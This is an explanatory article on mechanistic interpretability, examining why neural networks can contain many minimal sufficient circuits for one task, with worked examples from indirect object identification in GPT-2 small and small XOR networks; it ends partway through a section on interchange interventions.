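# Non-uniqueness of minimal sufficient component sets in neural networks

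## Circuits, ablation and minimal sufficient sets

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what an artificial neural network does in terms of the computations of its internal parts. In much of the work on language models, researchers pick a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for a small set of the network's parts that still produces the behaviour when they disable everything else. They call such a set a circuit and offer it as the explanation of the behaviour.

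Two 2026 papers, which share an author (Jingcheng Niu), report that a single network can contain many minimal sufficient sets for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, take this as evidence that several mechanisms for the task exist side by side. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, conclude that the circuits they found are interchangeable versions of one computation. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a part, as disabling it, and as the behaviour surviving, and researchers define each of these in several ways.

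### The network as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It consists of layers, each containing several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, while the MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. Each of these components reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. At the end, the network uses this total to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

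Number the components in order and let y₀ stand for the encoded prompt. Then the output of component i, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write it, is

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁).

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, as most of this literature does. The term yⱼ in the input of component i is the edge from j to i. Because the input is a sum, a researcher can change that term for component i alone, while every other component that uses yⱼ still receives the original. Components and edges form a graph without loops that runs from the prompt to the output, and a circuit is a part of this graph.

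Most of the experiments concern GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Every component has an incoming edge from everything before it, and researchers usually give each head separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Counted this way, the model has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

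The network does not determine which graph a researcher must use. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list the level of detail among the choices a researcher makes before the search begins. The nodes can be whole heads, their separate inputs, single neurons, or a copy of each component for every position in the prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treated each attention head at each position as a separate node. They left the MLP blocks out of their circuit analysis, although the network could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first layer. Their circuit of 26 heads makes up 1.1% of the head-position pairs, which is not comparable to a percentage of edges.

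### The indirect object task

The standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI), comes from the same paper. The network receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues give a procedure that solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

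The names come in two orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object, B is the repeated subject, and the last letter is the answer. The sentence about the store is ABBA because its names run Mary, John, John, and the answer is Mary. "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to" is BABA because its names run John, Mary, John, and the answer is again Mary. The task looks the same to a reader in both orders, but some shortcuts work for only one. For example, a rule that copies the first name in the sentence gets every ABBA prompt right and every BABA prompt wrong.

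### What it means to ablate a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that lacks the information under study, then running the rest of the network. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggest this is because zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset. Removing that offset can then disrupt them even if the ablated component carried no information relevant to the task.

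Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a collection of prompts. The average removes whatever varies across the collection and keeps whatever stays constant, so the choice of collection matters. Because every IOI prompt repeats a name, an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which the network uses for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

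Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation or patching, replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves John and Mary about equally likely as continuations. Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite a 2022 argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing outputs with zeros or averages takes the network too far from states it could actually be in.

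Researchers can also apply these replacements to a single edge, so that only one downstream component receives the substitute. The components they keep recompute their outputs from inputs that now mix genuine and substituted terms.

A test can also be looser than it appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the circuit's edges, from source-level evaluation, which runs a larger circuit because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit.

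Unlike a zeroed component, a resampled or averaged one still supplies the sentence's grammar and general shape, and a circuit can rely on that. This problem motivated DiscoGP, a search method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). According to Chen and colleagues, circuits found with substituted activations typically fail when run on their own, with everything else set to zero. The DiscoGP paper calls a set of edges that works on its own a "sheaf".

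### How to tell whether the behaviour survives

Accuracy is the crudest of the usual metrics. For IOI, it is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name. The margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other, so it also measures how strongly the model favors one name. Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 for the intact GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, and the right name was more probable on 99.3% of them. Because logits are logarithmic, a margin of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

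Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The rest went to other tokens, of which accuracy and margin depend only on the rival name. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence includes every token. If P(t) is the probability that the full network assigns to token t, and Q(t) is the probability under ablation, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is zero only when P and Q agree on every token. The metrics therefore differ a good deal in strictness. A set of heads that kept a margin of only 0.1 on every prompt would score perfectly on accuracy, badly on margin, and very likely badly on KL divergence.

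Faithfulness measures how close a circuit comes to the full network on the researcher's chosen metric. Hanna and colleagues put different tasks on one scale by computing (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b the full network's score on the normal prompts and b′ its score on the corrupted ones. A value of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the full network does on the corrupted prompts. They aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges. Chen and colleagues, in the theoretical part of their paper, let accuracy fall by at most a fixed amount ε. Some tolerance is always present, whether or not a paper draws attention to it. Because all these scores are averages over prompts, a circuit can meet the standard and still fail on particular sentences.

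### Sufficient, minimal and smallest

A set of components is sufficient if the behaviour persists, within the stated tolerance, when everything outside the set is ablated. The whole network is sufficient, so sufficiency alone explains little. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one component makes it insufficient, and smallest if no sufficient set has fewer components. Every smallest sufficient set is minimal, because removing a component would leave a set too small to be sufficient, but a minimal sufficient set is not always smallest.

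Take a network with four heads, a, b, c and d, which add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the margin. An ablated head adds nothing, and the behaviour needs a margin of at least 4. No head gets there alone. Of the six pairs, {b,d} and {c,d} stop at 3, while the other four reach the mark:

- {a,b}, with a margin of 5
- {a,c}, also with 5
- {a,d}, with 4
- {b,c}, with 4

Any three heads include at least one of these pairs, so no larger set is minimal and the list is complete. The sets {a,d} and {b,c} share no heads, so no head belongs to all four sets. Even a, the largest contributor, is not required, because the contributions of the other three heads add up to 5.

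The non-uniqueness in this example does not depend on backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, which lie idle until another head fails. The intact network produces a margin of 8 where 4 is enough, so several different sets of heads can be removed without making the margin too small.

All four sets have two members, so each is also a smallest sufficient set. If we add a fifth head, e, that contributes 4 by itself, {e} becomes the only smallest sufficient set. The four pairs are still minimal because each fails if it loses a member, so a researcher who asks only for a set without superfluous parts has five to choose from.

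Hanna and colleagues, following the literature they cite, describe a circuit as "the minimal computation subgraph" that is faithful to the full model's behaviour. The phrase fits only a network with one such subgraph. The four-head network has more than one, so the phrase does not identify a particular circuit there.

In the example, the heads' contributions add up, so testing the removal of one head at a time is as good as testing every smaller set. This is no longer true when components interact. Suppose that head x adds 4 to the margin, and that y and z each subtract 2 if the other is absent but have no net effect together. Then {x,y,z} reaches 4 and becomes insufficient if any one head is removed, so it counts as minimal by the definition above, even though x alone is sufficient.

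Wang and colleagues also use the term "minimality", but for a much weaker criterion than the one used here. A circuit meets their criterion if, for each component, removing some group of the circuit's other components first makes that component matter. The full set {a,b,c,d} meets it because every head changes the margin regardless of which other heads are present. By the definition used here, the set is sufficient but far from minimal.

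### How the search methods choose

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so it has 2^32,491 possible sets of edges, a number with nearly 9,800 digits. Any search method can test only a tiny fraction of them.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the incoming edges one at a time with their values on a corrupted prompt. If replacing an edge raises the KL divergence from the full network by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes that edge and runs the next test on the reduced graph. On a task in which the model must complete a range of years, ACDC kept 68 edges. The order in which it tests a component's incoming edges is a setting of the algorithm, and Conmy and colleagues note one case in which the order affected their results.

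The four-head network shows why. Suppose a procedure drops a head whenever the remaining total stays at 4 or above. If it visits the heads in the order a, b, c, d, it drops a, keeps b and c, drops d, and ends with {b,c}. In the reverse order, the same rule gives {a,b}, which is also minimal.

ACDC's own rule differs slightly, because it compares τ with the damage from each single removal and sets no fixed limit on the total damage. Applying this rule to the margin in the four-head network with a τ of 2 would remove only d and leave {a,b,c}, which has one head too many. A τ of 2.5 would remove b, c and d and leave a alone, which is not sufficient. No value of τ yields any of the four minimal sets.

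Gradient methods avoid testing edges one at a time. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) as a search method. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting an edge by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. This linear approximation scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the largest scores. The approximation can be poor. Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between estimated and actual effects (R² = 0.27) on a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, though the resulting circuits still matched human-made ones well. EAP also cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum in the intact network and its gradient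 there is zero.

EAP-IG, the variant by Hanna and colleagues, avoids this by averaging the gradient over several inputs (five in their experiments) on the line between the corrupted and the normal prompt. It also detects edges that look unimportant at the normal prompt only because the response is flat there.

Both variants score each edge independently of which other edges will be kept, a weakness Bhaskar and colleagues point out in EAP. Ranking the four heads with k = 2 returns {a,b} or {a,c}, but never {b,c}, which is just as sufficient.

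A third family of methods learns the whole set at once. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that controls the blend of the edge's normal and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence low while reducing the share of surviving edges to a target, and the method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. DiscoGP works similarly, but a switched-off edge contributes zero. In the DiscoGP paper's results, its circuits contain about 2–3% of the edges. Both methods draw random numbers during training, and Chen and colleagues point out that the masks' starting values are a further source of randomness. Two runs on the same network and prompts may therefore produce different sets.

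None of these procedures checks at the end that every remaining edge is needed. They return a small set of edges that passes a faithfulness test. This set must contain a minimal sufficient set, because one can keep deleting edges until no more can be removed without failing the test, but it may also contain many other edges.

### Overlap, and how much of it is chance

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones. In the four-head network, {a,b} and {a,c} share one head out of three, so their IoU is 1/3. For circuits, researchers usually count edges, and two circuits can share many heads but few of the edges between them.

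A low figure means little without a baseline. Suppose one circuit contains a fraction p of all edges and another a fraction q, each chosen at random. They will share about pq of the edges, and together they will cover about p + q − pq, so their overlap by chance alone is roughly

pq / (p + q − pq).

The overlap expected by chance is 1.5% for two circuits with 3% of the edges each, and 33% for two that each take half the network. The overlap of {a,b} and {a,c} is therefore about what two random pairs of heads would show. The formula is rough with only four heads, where the exact average is 39%, but the error is negligible with tens of thousands of edges. The baseline treats all edges as equally likely to be chosen, which favors the hypothesis of a shared mechanism, because any working circuit has to connect the prompt to the output and two circuits may exceed chance for that reason alone.

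Superfluous edges make low overlap between circuits harder to interpret. If two searches each return 1,000 edges and have 50 in common, their overlap is 2.6%, not far above the chance value of 1.6% for circuits of that size in GPT-2 small. If the 50 shared edges are sufficient by themselves, both circuits contain the same minimal sufficient set and the edges that differ are superfluous, but if they are not sufficient, the circuits may contain quite different minimal sufficient sets. The overlap is 2.6% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a further ablation of everything except the 50 shared edges.

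## The view that each behaviour has one circuit

Speaking of "the circuit" for a behaviour assumes that the network produces the behaviour in one way, and that a good enough search will find the parts responsible. Chen, Jin and colleagues, who reject this assumption, call it the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and describe it as central to the field but largely implicit. The strongest case for it is probably still the 2022 study of indirect object identification by Wang and colleagues, who identified the attention heads that matter, assigned each one a role, and tested some of the consequences.

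### The circuit for indirect objects

Their circuit has seven classes of heads, three of which correspond to the steps of the procedure described earlier. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

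Two previous token heads and four induction heads detect the repetition by another route. The previous token heads record at "went" that "John" came just before it, and the induction heads look up that record when "John" appears again. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled. The full circuit has 26 heads and includes some redundancy.

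Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for large drops in the margin. They then checked what the heads do. For example, if a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among its five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

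In their most telling experiment, Wang and colleagues studied the four S-inhibition heads, which carry one signal about which name is repeated and another about where it first appeared. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. Reversing both signals changed the average margin from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The margins in all six conditions roughly follow 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. A second, independent route to the answer would still have favored "Mary", so the reversal would probably have been weaker.

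Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to look for inputs on which the network makes mistakes. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

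### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full network, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the heads in K. F is the average margin when everything outside a given set is ablated.

For a circuit C to be faithful to a model M, |F(M) − F(C)| must be small. The full model's margin, F(M), is 3.56, and the margin of the 26-head circuit is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full margin. Other researchers later re-measured this percentage using different ablations.

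Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit and the network have to match closely when intact and when the same components are removed from each.

Minimality requires that for every head v in C there is some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. This is the weaker sense of minimality from the previous section.

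The completeness criterion lets this view handle redundancy. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical, separate routes, C₁ and C₂, that succeeds if either one does. C₁ alone is sufficient and perfectly faithful. But removing K = C₁ from both the circuit and the network leaves nothing of the circuit, while the network still performs the task through C₂. C₁ is therefore incomplete, and a complete circuit must contain both routes. This larger circuit also passes their minimality test, because each part of C₁ becomes necessary once C₂ is removed.

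A defender of the one-circuit view can accept that a network has many minimal sufficient sets and reply that each is a fragment of the circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this argument about search methods in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They attribute the variation between runs largely to "OR gates", where any one of several incoming edges is enough. A search that rewards small circuits keeps one of these edges and drops the rest, and the edge it keeps can change from run to run.

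Checking the full criterion takes a lot of computation, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Many researchers instead use the complement test, in which they remove the whole circuit from the network and see whether the behaviour disappears. This checks completeness only for K = C.

The four-head network from the previous section shows how much weaker that is. Its heads a, b, c and d add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the margin, and the behaviour needs 4. Removing {a,b} leaves a margin of 3, so {a,b} passes the complement test, and so does {a,c}. The other two minimal sufficient sets, {a,d} and {b,c}, fail it because removing either one leaves the other, which is sufficient. Removing b from both the circuit {a,b} and the full network leaves the circuit with 3, which is too little, and the network with 6, which is enough. So {a,b} is not complete, and neither is {a,c}. If we ask only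 whether the behaviour survives, the only complete set is the whole network, {a,b,c,d}.

Chen, Yang and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of gates. Besides OR gates, they define AND gates, which need all their incoming edges, and ADDER gates, which sum the contributions of their edges. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge per OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the complement test needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge per AND gate, because losing one edge is enough to disable an AND gate. In both cases, the choice of that one edge is arbitrary.

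One proposed remedy for missed edges is to combine two kinds of search. The usual search corrupts one edge at a time in a normal run, and it tends to miss OR edges because the other edges still carry the signal. The reverse search restores one edge at a time in a corrupted run. Restoring a single edge can switch an OR gate back on, so this search finds all the OR edges but can miss AND edges. Together, the two searches should recover every edge of every gate.

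### Backup heads and self-repair

Real networks have no labelled gates, and their redundancy is messier than two identical routes. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Other late heads now did the copying, and the negative name movers reduced the margin less than before, with one of them now increasing it.

The researchers added the eight strongest of the new heads to the circuit, a choice they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two copy both names about equally, one favours the wrong name, and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. A workshop version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads instead of 26. So the choice of which heads to include was partly a matter of judgement, although the researchers report that the exact choice of backup heads made little difference to the circuit's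 behaviour.

On the one-circuit view, backup heads are spare parts of a single mechanism. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages robustness to damage.

McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in factual recall. When they removed one attention layer, another increased its effect. They ask which is responsible for the output, the layer that has the effect in the intact network or those that compensate after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads of the language model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still caused a small, noticeable change in the logits.

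The newest account challenges the idea that spare parts wait for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already at work in the intact network, pushing against the component that the researcher later ablates. They vary the strength λ of an upstream signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measure how much a downstream component r contributes to the right answer. They find an approximately straight line:

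E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

If the slope γ_r is negative, r is a "counterweight". For example, a component with own_r = 1 and γ_r = −2 contributes −1 in the intact network and 1 when the signal is gone. In an ablation study, it would appear to have started compensating for the lost signal, but its response to the signal never changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream components in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a task of judging statements true or false. Of these components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. That proportion may not be typical, because the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect fit the law, and all seven were counterweights.

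If they are right, compensating heads belong to the network's normal computation, which is a better reason to include them in the circuit than their usefulness after damage. Ablation results would also be harder to interpret, because removing a component also changes the effect of the heads that counteract it. Chen, Jin and colleagues object that backup heads cannot account for IOI circuits that share few edges and each work without the other.

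### Benchmarks with a target

The easiest way for researchers to compare search methods is to build a network whose circuit they already know. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program determines which edges the transformer uses to compute its output. A search method scores well if it returns those edges.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. The benchmark scores methods by how well they rank the circuit's edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. This scoring assumes a single correct circuit, since it counts an edge outside the planted circuit as an error even if the edge belongs to another sufficient set.

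For ordinary models, where nobody knows the right circuit, Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They compute two scores from the resulting curve. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so the best value is 0, and a method scores well if even its small circuits match the model. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that perform the task well.

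Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that rewarding small size also presumes a unique core. That seems too strong, because two methods could return circuits with no edges in common and receive exactly the same CMD. But the score can still work against completeness, because once a circuit includes one of two parallel routes, including the other adds edges and may not improve faithfulness.

A method that finds small, faithful circuits may not recover a planted circuit. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of replacing each edge separately, had the best CMD (lower is better) for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02 against 0.75 for random circuits. On the model with the planted IOI circuit, it scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44. This contrast is suggestive at most, because the two results come from different networks and Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this slow method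 on fewer examples.

### How far published circuits meet the criteria

Wang and colleagues reported the first failure themselves. Their circuit looked complete when they removed random sets of heads, or one class at a time. They then built sets one head at a time, looking for ones whose removal would make the circuit and the full network disagree. The gap between the two reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes, for example two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the researchers could not say what the heads had in common.

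They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. By their class counts it has 13 heads, all of them among the original 26. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Random and class-by-class removals showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but both did about equally badly under the targeted search. Since half of the 26 heads already suffice, the full circuit is not a minimal sufficient set as defined here. The additional heads did not make it complete either.

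*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies three statistical tests to six published circuits. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property, and the circuit fails if the data contradict that hypothesis.

The equivalence test's null hypothesis is that the circuit and the network are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. To pass at the chosen tolerance, the circuit must outscore the network on between 40% and 60% of prompts. A circuit that scores slightly lower than the network on nearly every prompt would fail, even though its average faithfulness might look excellent.

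The null hypothesis of the independence test is that, once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score is statistically independent of the full network's score. This is a strict form of the complement test, because the remaining network can fail it even if it performs the task poorly.

The minimality test checks whether each edge in the circuit is necessary. Shi and colleagues add random paths, which they assume are useless, to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge of the original circuit has a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals. If the data contradict this for any edge, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge and fails the test.

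| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Computing a proportion | Compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Toy transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (next variable name in Python documentation) | Toy transformer | fail | fail | pass |
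| IOI | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than (completing a range of years) | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a violation. The failures are more informative. Both GPT-2 circuits failed all three tests, and only the circuits that researchers had built into the network passed all three.

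The GPT-2 circuits are still far from arbitrary. On a looser test, both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. Removing either one also did more damage than removing a random set of the same size, whether drawn from the rest of the network or from all of it.

The failures on minimality can be interpreted in more than one way. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. But a circuit that includes two parallel routes, as completeness requires, will contain edges that look unnecessary when removed one at a time. Some of the apparently unnecessary edges in the IOI circuit may belong to such routes.

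The failure on independence is harder to dismiss. When the IOI circuit is removed, the rest of GPT-2 small still carries information about the task, which agrees with the large completeness gaps that Wang and colleagues found. A defender of the one-circuit view can reply that the search was unfinished and that a better circuit would include the missing parts, but neither study shows how large that circuit would have to be.

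## The view that many circuits coexist: complete enumeration in small networks

When two searches of GPT-2 small return different circuits, a defender of the one-circuit view can blame the searches, because nobody can check all 2^32,491 sets of edges. In a network with 18 edges, a computer can try every set, so any remaining ambiguity must come from the network itself or from the criteria for a good explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran this test on miniature multilayer perceptrons, which have layers of neurons but no attention heads. In one of them, they found dozens of circuits that performed the task perfectly and, on average, hundreds of ways to interpret each circuit.

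### What identifiability means

Méloux and colleagues borrow the word "identifiable" from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if different values would produce different distributions of data. If a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels, their individual weights are not identifiable. Repeated weighings give a more precise total, but no number of them is enough to work out how much each parcel weighs.

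For explanations of neural networks, the criteria an explanation must meet take the place of the data. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets a fixed set of criteria. If several do, a better search cannot narrow them down, because it can only find more candidates that meet the criteria.

An explanation in this sense consists of an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. Méloux and colleagues examine each part separately, so two explanations compete if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They describe the competing explanations they found as incompatible, which is a strong word for some of them. Explanations that put the same algorithm in different places contradict each other only if the network computes the answer in just one place, which is the assumption in dispute. Two different algorithms for the same neurons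 conflict more directly.

The researchers distinguish two strategies for finding explanations. In the first, "where-then-what", one finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what it computes. The study of indirect object identification described above largely follows this order. In the second, "what-then-where", one starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a part of the network that implements it.

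### Every circuit in an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which makes 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 edges and at most 2^18 = 262,144 subgraphs. They ran every subgraph as a standalone network, so a deleted edge contributed nothing, as in zero ablation. They found 85 perfect circuits. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the choice of prompts could not have favoured one circuit over another.

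They then looked for every consistent way to read each circuit as a set of logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. Multiplying that average by the number of circuits gives about 45,500 explanations of one network with six hidden neurons.

A smaller network, built by hand, illustrates what these counts include. Its four hidden neurons, h₁ to h₄, feed directly into the output, which is 1 if the score in the last column is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

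| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) | h₃ = x₁ + x₂ | h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pair {h₁,h₂} computes XOR by itself, since one of the two neurons is active whenever the inputs differ. So does {h₃,h₄}, by a different method: h₃ counts the ones, and h₄ cancels the count if there are two. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six are perfect:

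- {h₁,h₂}
- {h₃,h₄}
- {h₁,h₂,h₄}
- {h₁,h₃,h₄}
- {h₂,h₃,h₄}
- all four neurons

Only the first two are minimal sufficient sets. Each of the others still works after the removal of some neuron. (Adding a neuron is not always harmless, though. {h₁,h₂,h₃} fails, because h₃ pushes the score for (1,1) up to 2 and h₄ is not there to cancel it.)

The six perfect circuits here include only two minimal ones, and the same distinction applies to the 85. If a perfect circuit used 11 of the 18 edges, and adding any combination of the other seven did no harm, that circuit and its supersets would already make up 2^7 = 128 perfect circuits. So all 85 could, in principle, contain the same minimal sufficient set. The published total is also compatible with all 85 being minimal, which would be true if no perfect circuit contained another.

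The enumeration lists every perfect circuit, so it can also show which ones are minimal. A perfect circuit is minimal if it contains no other circuit on the list, because removing any edge or group of edges then breaks it. This test is stricter than removing one edge at a time, which would miss a pair of superfluous edges that cancel each other. Anyone who reruns the experiment could count the minimal circuits in moments, and that count would be much more informative about rival mechanisms than the total of 85.

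A series of posts repeats the enumeration on an XOR network with only two neurons per hidden layer, and provides some evidence that superfluous edges don't fully explain why many circuits work. In one post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, additional counterfactual tests single out one set of neurons but leave a tie between circuits that connect those neurons with different edges. Some of the tied circuits do not contain one another, but two such circuits could still both contain the same smaller working circuit.

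The 85 perfect circuits can also be reconciled with the one-circuit view because the metric that Méloux and colleagues use for circuits, "circuit error", measures only how well a circuit replicates the behaviour. It tests sufficiency but not completeness. Requiring completeness as well would leave only one circuit for the four-neuron network, but that circuit is the whole network, as with the four heads in the earlier example.

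### How one circuit gets hundreds of readings

Reading a neuron as a logic gate requires deciding which of its activation values count as "on". In the circuit {h₃,h₄}, h₃ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if "on" means at least 1, and an AND gate if "on" means 2. h₄ is an AND gate under either definition.

Méloux and colleagues require mapping consistency, meaning that the labels must match the computation from one step to the next. This excludes the second reading of h₃, as an AND gate. If h₃ and h₄ were both AND gates, both would be off for (0,0) and for (0,1), yet the circuit gives different outputs for these inputs. The OR reading is consistent, and under it the circuit computes "h₃ and not h₄".

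But one can also swap "on" and "off" for either neuron. The OR gate then becomes a NOR gate, and the output gate changes to compensate. Two neurons therefore allow four consistent readings of the same computation. In a network with six hidden neurons, relabelling can multiply the number of readings by at most 2^6 = 64. If the average of 535.8 readings per circuit includes relabelled versions, merging them would still leave at least eight on average.

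In the full four-neuron network, h₃ can be labeled either an OR gate or an AND gate, since h₁ and h₂ already determine the answer. Even with every label fixed, the output could be read as either "h₁ or h₂" or "h₃ and not h₄". The two formulas agree on all four inputs, and the actual output is a sum that uses all four neurons. The question of which formula the network really uses may have no answer at this level of description.

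One could try to distinguish the circuits by testing them on other inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), {h₁,h₂} has a score of 0 and {h₃,h₄} has a score of 1, so they classify the input differently, and the full network's classification matches that of {h₃,h₄}. At (0.3, 0), both circuits classify the input as 0, while the full network classifies it as 1. All three compute XOR perfectly on its four inputs, but they are different functions elsewhere.

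### Starting from the algorithm

The second strategy uses a stricter test, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations that supposedly carry a variable of the algorithm with their values from another input, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. IIA is the share of these interventions that produce a match.

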